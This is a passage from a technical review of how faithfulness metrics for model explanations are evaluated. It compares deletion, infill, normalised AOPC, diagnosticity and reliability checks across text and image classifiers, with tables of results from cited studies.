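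One of its examples is a film review with the words "gorgeous, witty, seductive". For Llama 3.1-8B, the gradient selected the word "a" and none of the adjectives. This selection lost to every random set, for a win rate of 0%.

The table gives average win rates for attention weights on e-SNLI's short sentence pairs and on IMDB's long film reviews.

| Model | e-SNLI, deletion | e-SNLI, infill | IMDB, deletion | IMDB, infill |
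|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 86.4% | 42.6% | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 85.2% | 74.0% | 52.5% | 75.3% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 77.3% | 77.5% | 94.9% | 96.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 71.1% | 67.5% | 83.8% | 89.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 63.7% | 65.5% | 84.6% | 80.5% |

For Llama 3.2-3B on e-SNLI, attention looks excellent under deletion but worse than chance under infill. On the long IMDB reviews, the same model's win rate rises from 71.3% under deletion to 91.8% under infill. Infill raises the IMDB win rate for four of the seven models. Qwen's high win rates barely change between the two methods on either dataset, which makes them more believable.

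Across 28 comparisons of attention, switching the replacement moved five results across ICE's threshold for positive evidence and only three across the 50% line. The 44-point fall is therefore an extreme case, but a researcher could not have predicted it from the deletion result alone.

Infill can also bias the scores. A check of 490 infilled texts found label-related words in 3.7% of them, and the list of forbidden words did not cover the topic words in AG News, a dataset of news articles. Even fillers that look harmless may preserve part of the signal, in which case infill understates how faithful an explanation is.

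On 100 short reviews classified by GPT-2, attention had a win rate of 59.8% under deletion and the gradient had 52.8%. Under masking, which replaced the words with an "unknown word" token, attention fell to 12.9% and the gradient to 22.0%, so the gradient ranked higher. An unsuitable replacement can therefore reverse a ranking in text as well as in images. The result isn't evidence that the gradient is better, because GPT-2 produces degenerate output when its input contains such tokens.

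### What a comparison with random sets cancels

Under deletion, 18 of ICE's 56 English results were below 50%, meaning that the explanation did worse than randomly chosen words. Only four of these were for attention, and the other 14 were half of the 28 gradient results. Some results were just below 50%, such as 49.4% for DeepSeek's attention on AG News, and may be due to chance.

Comparing with random sets does not remove the influence of the replacement. Suppose the drop in score is E(S) + A(S), where E is the effect of losing the evidence in S and A is the effect of the altered input being strange. Subtracting the average over random sets R of the same size leaves

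[E(S) − average E(R)] + [A(S) − average A(R)].

The second bracket is zero if the strangeness depends only on how many features are missing and not on which ones. For example, a model may lose some confidence whenever a text is 20% shorter, and that loss cancels. But removing a verb or a negation can damage a sentence more than removing an adverb, so the bracket can be nonzero if an explanation selects verbs more often than chance would.

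The evidence term has the same weakness, because what counts as losing a feature depends on what replaces it. In the linear example with x = (0.1, 1), removing a random feature lowers the score by 0.6 on average with zeros and by 0.75 with subtracted noise. An explanation that puts feature 1 first therefore does 0.4 worse than random with zeros and 0.25 better with subtracted noise. The masking results for GPT-2 suggest the same, since all of those win rates already include a comparison with random sets.

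For images, a random choice of pixels is an especially poor control. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) notes that removing scattered pixels lowers a network's performance even apart from the information lost. Heat maps usually select connected regions, and removing those disturbs the image differently.

Brocki and Chung use a better-matched control. They take the heat map of a different photograph, shift it by 10 to 100 pixels in each direction, and remove the pixels it selects. The removed area has the typical shape for that attribution method but doesn't depend on the photograph under test. From these runs they estimate an upper limit on the damage due to artefacts, and report each method's score as a range. With blur as the replacement and up to 20% of the pixels removed, all four methods they tested still beat a random ranking, and SmoothGrad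 did best.

Their estimate assumes that artefacts do not depend on the photograph. This assumption may fail when the shape of the removed region reveals the object, as it can under ROAR. A similar control for text would draw random words with the same mix of positions and parts of speech as the words the explanation selects.

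## Whether a score can rise without a better explanation

Even with a suitable replacement and a well-matched random control, a higher score does not always mean a better explanation. The model may allow higher scores, the explanation may cover more of the input, or researchers may have designed the explanation to score well.

### Models with different ranges

Removing a rationale can lower a model's output only as far as the model lets it fall. A model that already leans towards "positive" when it sees an empty review has little to lose. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, therefore compare each score with the null difference, D = s(x) − s(empty):

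Normalised comprehensiveness = [s(x) − s(x∖r)] / D

Normalised sufficiency = 1 − [s(x) − s(r)] / D

Both scores are limited to between 0 and 1, and higher is better. Suppose classifiers A and B both give the same review a 0.90 probability of being positive, but B leans towards "positive" by default.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Output for an empty review | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Output without the rationale | 0.50 | 0.63 |
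| Output for the rationale alone | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Normalised comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Normalised sufficiency (higher is better) | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Normalising reverses both comparisons. B's output could fall by only 0.30, and removing the rationale accounts for 0.27 of that.

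Carton and colleagues found the same effect in human rationales for Wikipedia comments labelled for personal attacks. Annotators highlighted almost nothing in harmless comments, yet these nearly empty rationales scored high on sufficiency because the model predicted "no attack" by default. Normalisation showed that they were barely more informative than an empty rationale. But the normalised score is unstable for such default predictions because D is close to zero, so a tiny change in output can shift the score substantially.

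The model's output on the empty input also doesn't show how the output falls as features are removed. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with four small models whose features are all 1 when present. The table gives the lowest and highest average drop that any removal order can produce over the four steps.

| Model | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄ | 0.50 | 0.75 |
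| 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄ | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 0.7(x₁ or x₂) + 0.3(x₃ or x₄) | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| 0.7(x₁ and x₂) + 0.3(x₃ and x₄) | 0.65 | 0.925 |

All four models output 1 for the full input and 0 for the empty one, so dividing by the null difference doesn't change their scores. But a perfect explanation scores 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second, because the second relies mostly on one feature. Even the worst possible ranking for the "and" model scores higher than the best possible ranking for the "or" model.

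Edin and colleagues rescale each score by the limits for that model and input:

Normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest).

To find the exact limits, they try every removal order. A 12-word text has 479,001,600 possible orders, so they use beam search for longer texts. The search tries each word as the first to remove, keeps the B most promising choices (B is the beam size), extends each by every remaining word, and again keeps the best B. One run looks for the highest score and another for the lowest. A beam size of 5 was enough for most datasets, but AG News needed 1,000. With a beam size of 5, a 100-word text took about a minute on a data-centre GPU, and a 512-token text took about ten minutes.

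On short Yelp reviews, the upper limit averaged about 0.3 for one RoBERTa model and 0.8 for one BERT model. A score of 0.25 is therefore close to the best possible for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model. The next table gives the Kendall rank correlation between rankings before and after normalisation on longer texts. A correlation of 1 means that the order did not change.

| Dataset | Models, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency | Methods, comprehensiveness | Methods, sufficiency |
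|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Normalisation often changed the rankings of models a lot but mostly preserved the rankings of attribution methods on a single model. For a single input, it cannot reorder the methods, because it subtracts the same number from each method's score and divides by the same number. It can reorder their averages only by giving more weight to inputs with a narrow range.

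Edin and colleagues list eleven studies that compared unnormalised scores across models, including Hase and colleagues' work on models trained with random masks. Those models' lower comprehensiveness may partly reflect a lower maximum possible score. Even after normalisation, the best attribution method on long Yelp reviews scored 0.75 on a BERT model and 0.44 on a RoBERTa model. Edin and colleagues suspect that the RoBERTa model fits the methods' assumptions less well, but have not tested this.

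### Explanations of different sizes

Some explanations score pairs of words or pairs of phrases instead of single words. For the sentences "the man is asleep" and "the man is awake", the top item might be "asleep", the pair "asleep" and "awake", or the pair "is asleep" and "is awake". Removing the top item would take out one, two or four words, which gives the phrase pair an advantage on comprehensiveness.

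In *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) compare all three types using the same number of distinct words. They count the distinct words in the top phrase pairs, then add single words or word pairs from the other explanations until they reach that number. In the example, they would compare the phrase pair with four single words or two non-overlapping word pairs.

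The 12 comparisons covered two models, two datasets and three underlying attribution techniques. Single words had the best comprehensiveness in seven comparisons and word pairs in the other five. Phrase pairs had the best sufficiency in seven, probably because whole phrases are easier for a model to interpret on their own. The budget makes the comparison fairer, but the test ignores the pairing. It removes "asleep" and "awake" in the same way whether the explanation lists them separately or as a pair that the model compares.

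Matching word counts is harder when a test uses the attribution values. Ordinary comprehensiveness treats all the words in a rationale alike, even if one has a score of 0.9 and another 0.2. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, propose soft versions that blank out part of each word. For a word with score a, each number in its embedding is kept with probability a in the sufficiency test and 1 − a in the comprehensiveness test. If the embedding has 768 numbers, a word with a score of 0.8 keeps about 614 of them in the sufficiency test and about 154 in the comprehensiveness test. They then normalise the results as Carton and colleagues do.

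They judged the metrics by diagnosticity, which is how often a metric prefers a method's explanation to a random one.

| Metric | Hard version | Soft version |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.394 | 0.529 |
| Sufficiency | 0.349 | 0.462 |

The soft versions did better in 16 of 18 comparisons, but 0.529 is only slightly above the 0.5 expected by chance. Limiting scores to between 0 and 1 creates ties, which count against a metric. This may help explain why three of the four averages are below 0.5.

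In soft metrics, the size of a method's scores also affects how much of the input is kept, a problem that *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* identified in 2026. The paper studies a version for language models that either keeps or removes each word's whole vector. The expected number of words kept is then the sum of the scores. A method that gives four words scores of 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2 keeps 1.6 of them on average, while one that gives half those scores keeps 0.8. The table shows the effect on IMDB film reviews with a Llama model. Grad-ELLM, the paper's own method, combines gradients with attention.

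| Method | Words kept on average | Soft sufficiency (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 80 | 0.132 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Gradient | 21 | 0.087 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |

Random scores beat every established method in the table because they keep about four times as many words, or more.

To correct this, the researchers raise every score to a power α, chosen so that the new scores average a target share π. They repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and take the area under the curve. The correction preserves the order of the words but not the proportions between their scores. In the four-word example with π = 0.4, the larger scores stay the same, while the halved ones become roughly 0.61, 0.42, 0.29 and 0.29. Both explanations now keep 1.6 words on average, but they can still get different results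 even though they originally differed only in scale.

After the correction, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency on both Llama and Mistral, as they should. But on comprehensiveness, random scores still beat attention and Value Zeroing on one model, and the gradient and input × gradient on the other. Grad-ELLM had the best average comprehensiveness on both models, but the researchers had chosen the number of layers it uses for each dataset and model based on its results on these same metrics.

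### Searching for the highest score

Choosing settings by their score is a mild form of optimising an explanation for a metric. In *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, Zhou and Shah (2022) argue for optimising openly. They ask why we should use LIME or SHAP instead of searching for the explanation with the best scores, if comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure the quality of an explanation.

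Zhou and Shah call a metric solvable if one can search for the explanation that maximises it. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are well suited to such a search because both depend only on the model's outputs and on how the explanation ranks the words. Both are also sums over removal steps, so a beam search can compare unfinished rankings. Edin and colleagues adapted this beam search to find the limits. Zhou and Shah used it to maximise comprehensiveness minus sufficiency for a RoBERTa sentiment classifier, on sentences that averaged 19 words.

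| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 |
| Gradient | 0.327 | 0.108 |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 |

The search was also slightly faster than LIME with a beam of 100, and more than ten times faster with a beam of 1.

The obvious objection is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. Zhou and Shah looked for signs of this. The search did best on a metric they had not optimised, the share of words that must be removed before the prediction changes, with 25.2% against 28.1% for LIME. But it did worse than LIME at matching the effects of removing single words, with a rank correlation of 0.438 against 0.527. They also shuffled the rankings with random noise to check whether the search had found words that matter only in one particular combination.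 The search's scores fell slightly faster than those of the other methods on some metrics but stayed ahead on comprehensiveness.

These checks are also removal tests, so they may share the same faults. Zhou and Shah's test with planted cues is more independent. They randomised the labels, added or replaced words according to the new label, and measured what share of each method's top words were planted.

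| Planted cue | Beam search | LIME | SHAP | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A word added in both classes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| A sentence added in one class only | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| A sentence added in both classes | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Common words replaced in both classes | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

The search did best when only positive reviews contained an added sentence, because deleting that sentence produces what looks like a negative review. But when both classes contain one, deleting it produces a text unlike either class. Overall, the search found the planted words about as well as LIME, despite its clear lead on comprehensiveness.

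### Training an explainer on the curve

Møller and colleagues aim to optimise the insertion and deletion scores for images. Their method, Ra-NEM, trains a second network to produce a heat map from the classifier's internal representations, while the classifier stays unchanged. For each training image, they pick a random number k, keep the k highest-ranked pixels, replace the rest with zeros, blur or noise, and reward the heat map if the class probability stays high. The average of this reward over all values of k is the area under the insertion curve. They argue that the same training covers deletion, but their deletion curve removes the lowest-ranked pixels first, not the highest-ranked, so the training does not directly target the usual deletion score.

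They trained on 10,000 ImageNet photographs and tested on 1,000 others, using insertion minus deletion as the score.

| Method | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | VGG16 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.607 | 0.468 | 0.395 | 0.506 |
| RISE | 0.568 | 0.253 | 0.532 | 0.336 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.397 | 0.332 | 0.313 | 0.456 |

Ra-NEM had the best average of nine methods, 0.494, and came first on three of the four networks and fifth on the other, VGG16. Møller and colleagues suggest it ranked lower there because it predicts a heat map for each new image without running any tests on that image, and sometimes highlights the wrong area.

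It also did well on other metrics, though these vary in how much they add:

- On ResNet50, zeroing 16.8% of the pixels in Ra-NEM's order was enough to change the prediction, compared with 24.2% for RISE. This test is so close to deletion that a good result is not surprising.
- Ra-NEM's heat maps changed least on average when small amounts of noise were present in the image. Stability is useful, but a heat map that never changed would be perfectly stable and explain nothing.
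- When Møller and colleagues randomised the classifier's weights, the new heat maps had an average rank correlation of only 0.051 with the old ones. This shows that the maps depend on the classifier, but Ra-NEM reads the classifier's internal representations, so scrambling them would be expected to change its output.

A version of Ra-NEM trained with noise as the only replacement scored 0.465 on ConvNeXt, almost the same as the 0.468 for the version trained with all three replacements. The test used only zeros and blur, so the noise-trained version's score cannot come just from learning the quirks of the replacements in the test.

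### Definition or proxy

Whether to optimise explanations for a metric depends on what the metric is for. If faithfulness means that removing the top-ranked features changes the output as much as possible, an explanation with a higher score is more faithful, and searching for it is the right method. Zhou and Shah recommend their search to practitioners on roughly these grounds. If the score is only a proxy for what the model used on the original input, a search will favour the score wherever the two differ. It may pick words whose removal makes the text strange or, under ROAR, blurry heat maps.

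Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, show how much scores can improve while the explanations stay the same. They wrap the classifier in a second model that detects whether a text is complete, a rationale alone, or a text without its rationale. The wrapper passes complete texts to the original classifier. It sets the probability of the predicted class to 1 for a rationale alone and to 0 for a text without its rationale.

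On film reviews, this raised the comprehensiveness of attention-based rationales from 0.18 to 0.89 and left the classifier's F1 score at 92.4. Randomly chosen words scored 0.65 with the wrapper, far higher than any real method scored without it. The wrapped model does respond to removal this way, so someone who defines faithfulness by removal could defend the higher scores. But they don't help explain why a complete review was classified as positive, because the same classifier made that prediction with and without the wrapper.

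The wrapper proves that scores can rise without better explanations, but it doesn't show that Zhou and Shah's search or Ra-NEM raises them that way. To find out, researchers need evidence that the optimiser could not have used. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) report a parallel case involving plausibility in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*. They trained classifiers so that the attention weights in the last layer would match the words people had highlighted. Agreement rose from 35.6 to 78.6 on a scale where 100 is perfect. They also measured agreement using two attribution methods that trace the whole network and that the training had not targeted. It went from 59.0 to 64.5 with one and from 58.5 to 58.4 with the other. The classifiers had mostly learned to adjust the attention weights being checked, without relying much more on the highlighted words.

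One way to check a faithfulness score is to repeat the comparison on a model trained to handle missing features. If an optimised explanation loses its lead there, the lead probably came from how the ordinary model responds to unfamiliar inputs. On BoolQ, Hase and colleagues' random search beat LIME on the ordinary model but lost to it on the specially trained one. On SNLI and SST-2, it beat LIME on both models.

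Planted cues are a stricter check, because the optimiser has no access to the answer. Zhou and Shah's search had mixed results on such a test, but Møller and colleagues report none for Ra-NEM. They could train Ra-NEM on a classifier that has to rely on a watermark, and track the insertion score and the share of the heat map that falls on the watermark during training. If the score kept rising after that share stopped rising, the extra gains would not come from a better explanation.

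## How far the metrics agree, and what their disagreement means

Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed 362 publications on the automatic evaluation of explanations and sorted their measures into 41 groups, which cover faithfulness and other qualities such as brevity and stability. They found no consensus on which to use. The choice matters because the metrics can give opposite results, even for a single sentence.

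*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) scores four explanations of a classifier's prediction for the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". One metric is the share of top-ranked words that must be deleted before the prediction changes. LIME came first on this metric and last on sufficiency. Word omission, which scores each word by the drop in probability when that word alone is deleted, had the opposite ranks.

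Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, found that metrics also disagree about explanations of classifiers for tabular data. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning* (2026) applied two pass-or-fail tests to explanations that language models wrote in words, using about 310 from each of four models on the question-answering dataset ECQA. The tests disagreed on 36% to 54% of the explanations, depending on the model. The average was 48%, close to the 50% expected from two coin tosses.

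### Reliability tests from psychology

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) borrows its method from psychometrics, the study of psychological testing. In its analogy, the network is the person taking the tests, each attribution method is a test, each image is an examiner who gives all the tests, and the metric is the scoring method.

They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and compared four attribution methods and a Sobel edge filter on 10,000 test images. They used three metrics:

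- AOPC with the highest-ranked pixels removed first, where a large drop in output is good.
- AOPC with the lowest-ranked pixels removed first, where a small drop is good.
- The correlation between each pixel's attribution and the drop in output when that pixel alone is replaced. They estimated this from 100 pixels per image.

One of their checks was whether a metric ranks the attribution methods in the same order on every image. They measured this with Krippendorff's alpha,

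α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ,

where Dₒ is the observed disagreement between the images' rankings and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Identical rankings give 1 and random ones give about 0. The table shows α for the four attribution methods without the edge filter. The AOPC figures are for 100 removed pixels, about a tenth of each image.

| Metric | Average colour as replacement | Random colours as replacement |
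|---|---|---|
| AOPC, highest-ranked first | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| AOPC, lowest-ranked first | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Single-pixel correlation | 0.04 | 0.09 |

Researchers often call values of α below 0.65 unreliable. The highest value in the study, which included the edge filter, was 0.48. If there are only two methods and one ranks first on a share p of a large set of images, then α = (2p − 1)². In that case, an α of 0.65 means that one method ranks first on about 90% of the images, 0.37 means about 80%, and 0.04 means 60%.

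A low α makes it hard to know which explanation to trust for the next image, but it doesn't prove that the metric is faulty. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024), which reuses two of these checks, holds that a metric for choosing between methods should ideally rank them identically on every image. A correct metric would do this only if the same method were the most faithful one on every image. If two methods were equally faithful on average and each did better on half the images, a perfect metric would have an α of about 0.

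Tomsett and colleagues also correlated the metrics' scores with each other across images, separately for each attribution method. The correlation coefficient for single-pixel correlation and highest-first AOPC ranged from 0.00 for SHAP to 0.34 for plain gradients. The coefficient for the two versions of AOPC ranged from 0.11 for the edge filter to 0.77 for SHAP. They concluded that the metrics do not, in general, measure the same thing.

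The signs of these correlations are easy to misread, because a high AOPC is good when the highest-ranked pixels are removed first and bad when the lowest-ranked are removed first. If the correlations use the raw scores, the 0.77 for SHAP means that SHAP tended to look worst by one version on the images where it looked best by the other. This is probably because the network loses confidence in some images whichever pixels are removed, which raises both scores. That effect comes from the network and the image, as do the differing limits on AOPC that Edin and colleagues corrected for. The correlations also compare images with each other, so two metrics could rank the explanations of each image identically and still correlate weakly.

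The average rankings show the disagreement more clearly. When the lowest-ranked pixels were removed first, the edge filter and deep Taylor decomposition did best, SHAP came third and gradient × input came last. When the highest-ranked pixels were removed first, SHAP and gradient × input did best.

The edge filter did well without using the network, so a good score doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful. The filter gives low scores to large areas of flat colour, and replacing those with the average colour removes little that the network needs. SHAP and gradient × input did worse than random removal. They give negative scores to pixels that count against the predicted class, so those pixels were removed first. Removing evidence against a class can hardly raise a probability that is already above 0.99, as it was for 59% of the images. On the 1,600 images that the network classified with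 a confidence of 0.8 or less, both methods did better than random.

These results all come from one network, and Tomsett and colleagues present them as proof that metrics *can* be unreliable, not that they always are. They advise researchers to run the same checks on their own model and data.

### Which metrics rank alike

Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, compared far more metrics. Their benchmark, LATEC, applies 17 explanation methods to photographs, three-dimensional scans and point clouds (sets of points that describe a solid shape) and scores them on 20 metrics, 11 of them faithfulness metrics. The table shows where three of the methods ranked among the 17 on image data, by seven of the faithfulness metrics.

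| Metric | Occlusion | Integrated gradients | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 2 | 4 | 14 |
| Region perturbation (Samek and colleagues' AOPC test) | 3 | 6 | 16 |
| Pixel flipping | 16 | 10 | 17 |
| Deletion | 15 | 14 | 17 |
| Insertion | 12 | 5 | 17 |
| ROAD | 8 | 12 | 10 |
| Infidelity | 14 | 8 | 16 |

LIME ranked ninth or lower on all 11 metrics, so metrics can agree when a method does badly enough. Occlusion ranked anywhere from second to sixteenth. Klein and colleagues tested whether the metrics' ranks for a method varied less than random ranks would. For occlusion on images, the 11 faithfulness metrics failed this test with every network and dataset used. The metrics also disagreed especially strongly about attention-based methods.

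They trace much of the disagreement to how the metrics work. Pixel flipping, insertion and deletion all change the image a few pixels at a time, and they tend to rank methods alike. Metrics that correlate attributions with changes in output also tend to rank methods alike. ROAD fills in removed pixels so that the image stays similar to those the network was trained on, and its rankings were negatively correlated with those of pixel flipping and deletion.

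As with RISE and LIME, a method does well on a metric that resembles it. Occlusion does well on region perturbation because both replace square patches. It does worse on metrics that remove individual pixels, because it scores whole regions and doesn't show which pixels within them matter.

Klein and colleagues recommend using many metrics and reporting each method's average rank along with the spread of its ranks. Reporting the spread is sensible, but the average depends on which metrics are in the set. Three metrics that remove pixels in similar ways together have three times the weight of ROAD. Adding another variant of deletion would change the average without adding much evidence.

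### Telling a real explanation from a random one

Agreement cannot show which metric is right, so Chan and colleagues tried to measure how good each metric is. They define diagnosticity as the probability that a metric gives explanation u a better score than explanation v when u is in fact more faithful:

D = P(u scores better than v | u is more faithful than v).

Estimating diagnosticity requires pairs of explanations in which the more faithful one is known. The study pairs an explanation from an established method (LIME, word omission, gradients or integrated gradients) with one that gives every word a random score, on the assumption that the first is more faithful. It uses 8,000 such pairs for each of three text datasets and two classifiers, BERT and a convolutional network. The table gives the average diagnosticity in per cent and the average number of times the classifier has to run.

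| Metric | BERT | Convolutional network | Model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7 | 75.5 | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6 | 75.1 | 5 |
| Monotonicity | 73.3 | 74.9 | 87 |
| Correlation of importance and probability | 66.9 | 71.0 | 87 |
| Share of words removed before the prediction changes | 67.6 | 64.0 | 39 |
| Whether removing the top word changes the prediction | 8.1 | 10.5 | 1 |

Monotonicity adds words from least to most important and correlates their importance with the resulting probability. Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency because they have high diagnosticity and need little computation, and Tropeano and colleagues chose them for large language models because of this comparison. The two metrics clearly need less computation, but their diagnosticity is only slightly higher than monotonicity's. On the film-review dataset SST, monotonicity had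 the highest diagnosticity for both classifiers.

The presumption behind the pairs is reasonable on average, because an established method at least consults the model. It can still fail for individual pairs. Some of the explanations average the entries of each word's gradient, and this was the procedure that usually missed Bastings and colleagues' planted token in BERT. Chan and colleagues prove that if the presumption is wrong in a share ε of pairs, the measured diagnosticity is off by less than ε. They have no way to measure ε, though, and it can make a big difference. Suppose the presumption holds in 80% of pairs and a metric picks the more faithful explanation 90% of the time. Its measured diagnosticity is

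0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

A metric that is right only 74% of the time would get the same result if the presumption always held.

Shared flaws are a bigger worry, because word omission and comprehensiveness both delete words. If deleting a word changes BERT's output only because the sentence becomes ungrammatical, word omission will rank that word highly and comprehensiveness will give that ranking a high score. Diagnosticity counts this as a success. A measure of plausibility might also score well on diagnosticity, since established methods often select words that people would select, while random scores do not.

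Distinguishing LIME from random numbers is also easier than distinguishing it from integrated gradients, which is what researchers usually need a metric to do. A metric could be good at the first task and useless for the second.

Finally, ties count as failures. Removing one word seldom changes a prediction, so the metric in the last row gave both explanations the same score in up to 86% of pairs. Its 8% therefore does not mean that the random explanation scored higher in the other 92%. Ties may also partly explain why comprehensiveness did so much worse in Zhao and Aletras's tests.

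### Models with edited knowledge

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, study explanations written in words. Random text would make a poor comparison for these, so they instead make two versions of a language model that give the same answer for different reasons.

For example, they give one version the false information that Rihanna is a researcher, and the other that Rihanna is a lawyer. Both should answer no when asked whether Rihanna is a singer. "Rihanna is a researcher" then faithfully explains the first version's answer but not the second's. For the first version, a good metric should give this explanation a better score than "Rihanna is a lawyer".

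They tested seven metrics on two models with 7 and 9 billion parameters. Four of the metrics alter the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, and check how the answer changes. The table shows three metrics applied to chains of thought. "Filler tokens" replaces the reasoning with dots, and "paraphrasing" rewords it. CC-SHAP compares the input words that influenced the answer with those that influenced the explanation. Each cell gives the share of pairs scored correctly for Qwen, then Gemma.

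| Task | Filler tokens | Paraphrasing | CC-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking facts | 0.824 / 0.280 | 0.561 / 0.563 | 0.559 / 0.598 |
| Completing analogies | 0.554 / 0.551 | 0.561 / 0.509 | 0.318 / 0.939 |
| Counting objects | 0.432 / 0.266 | 0.609 / 0.581 | 0.539 / 0.506 |
| Reasoning in several steps | 0.515 / 0.470 | 0.510 / 0.535 | 0.490 / 0.540 |

The filler tokens metric looks excellent for fact checking with Qwen but much worse than chance with Gemma. Paraphrasing is the most consistent metric, scoring above 0.5 in all eight cells, although the difference from chance is statistically significant in only five. No metric was significantly better than chance on multi-step reasoning. Tests on models with up to 72 billion parameters showed no clear trend.

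Ties also lower these scores. Two metrics with pass-or-fail scores got between 0.000 and 0.077. When Zaman and Srivastava used a pass-or-fail version of the filler tokens metric for fact checking with Qwen, its result fell from 0.824 to 0.008. Comparing such results with the coin-toss baseline of 0.5 is unfair, because a metric that ties on every pair gets 0.

This design comes much closer to providing a known answer than a comparison with random scores does, but only if the edit worked. Zaman and Srivastava checked whether the edited model assigned a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation than to the other one. It nearly always did for fact-checking, but did so less than half the time for analogies, probably because the false information conflicted with well-known facts about capital cities. CC-SHAP's 0.318 on analogies could therefore mean either that the metric is bad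 or that it correctly reflected many failed edits.

Their results don't show whether comprehensiveness or sufficiency works, because they tested neither. But the same pairs of edited models could in principle be used to test metrics for attributions, including these two.

### Whether the scores predict usefulness

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, found that faithfulness scores were poor predictors of how much an explanation method helped people. Participants studied heat maps for an image classifier and then had to predict its output on new images. The tasks involved finding a classifier's bias, learning how it distinguished images that untrained people find hard to tell apart, and understanding its mistakes.

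This counts against using a deletion score to choose heat maps for a user interface. It is weaker evidence that the scores fail to measure faithfulness, because a faithful heat map may be too cluttered to learn from, and Jacovi and Goldberg's imagined punctuation highlights were unfaithful but would have helped people a great deal.

### Two correct scores that disagree

Much of this evidence is consistent with the metrics being poor measures of faithfulness. Some of the disagreement has a different cause, because metrics can disagree even when every score is exact.

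Suppose a classifier gives the review "Superb and never dull" a 0.90 probability of being positive. Explanation A highlights "superb", and explanation B highlights "never". The classifier's outputs are as follows.

| | A: "superb" | B: "never" |
|---|---|---|
| Output without the word | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Output for the word alone | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.10 | 0.30 |
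| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.05 | 0.40 |

Comprehensiveness favours B, which selects "never", because deleting that word leaves "superb and dull". Sufficiency favours A, which selects "superb", because that word is clearly positive by itself, while "never" means little alone. Neither measurement is wrong, since the output depends more on "never" even though "superb" by itself supports it better.

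The reversal can happen only when features interact. In an additive model, the two scores have the same sum for every rationale, so they always agree on which rationale is better. In this example the sums differ, at 0.15 for A and 0.70 for B.

This is also a problem for diagnosticity. If A came from LIME and B were random, comprehensiveness would score lower on diagnosticity for correctly measuring that the output depends more on "never".

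Shanklin and colleagues construct a case in which three metrics each favour a different explanation. Their model has four features and an output of 20. Removing the features one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The rationale for comprehensiveness and sufficiency is the two features with the highest attributions.

| Attributions | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
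|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

The first explanation perfectly predicts the effect of removing each feature but is the worst of the three on the other two metrics. Adding a feature never lowers the model's output, so the model isn't obviously strange.

### Comparison, assessment and aggregation

Shanklin and colleagues argue that most disagreement between metrics is of this kind. They describe a metric by three choices. The *comparison* is the set of altered inputs that the experimenter sets against the original. The *assessment* is what counts as a good response from the model to each one. The *aggregation* is how the experimenter combines the assessments into one number. In symbols,

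Faithfulness of e = 𝒜 over ω ~ ν of ℓ(ω; s),

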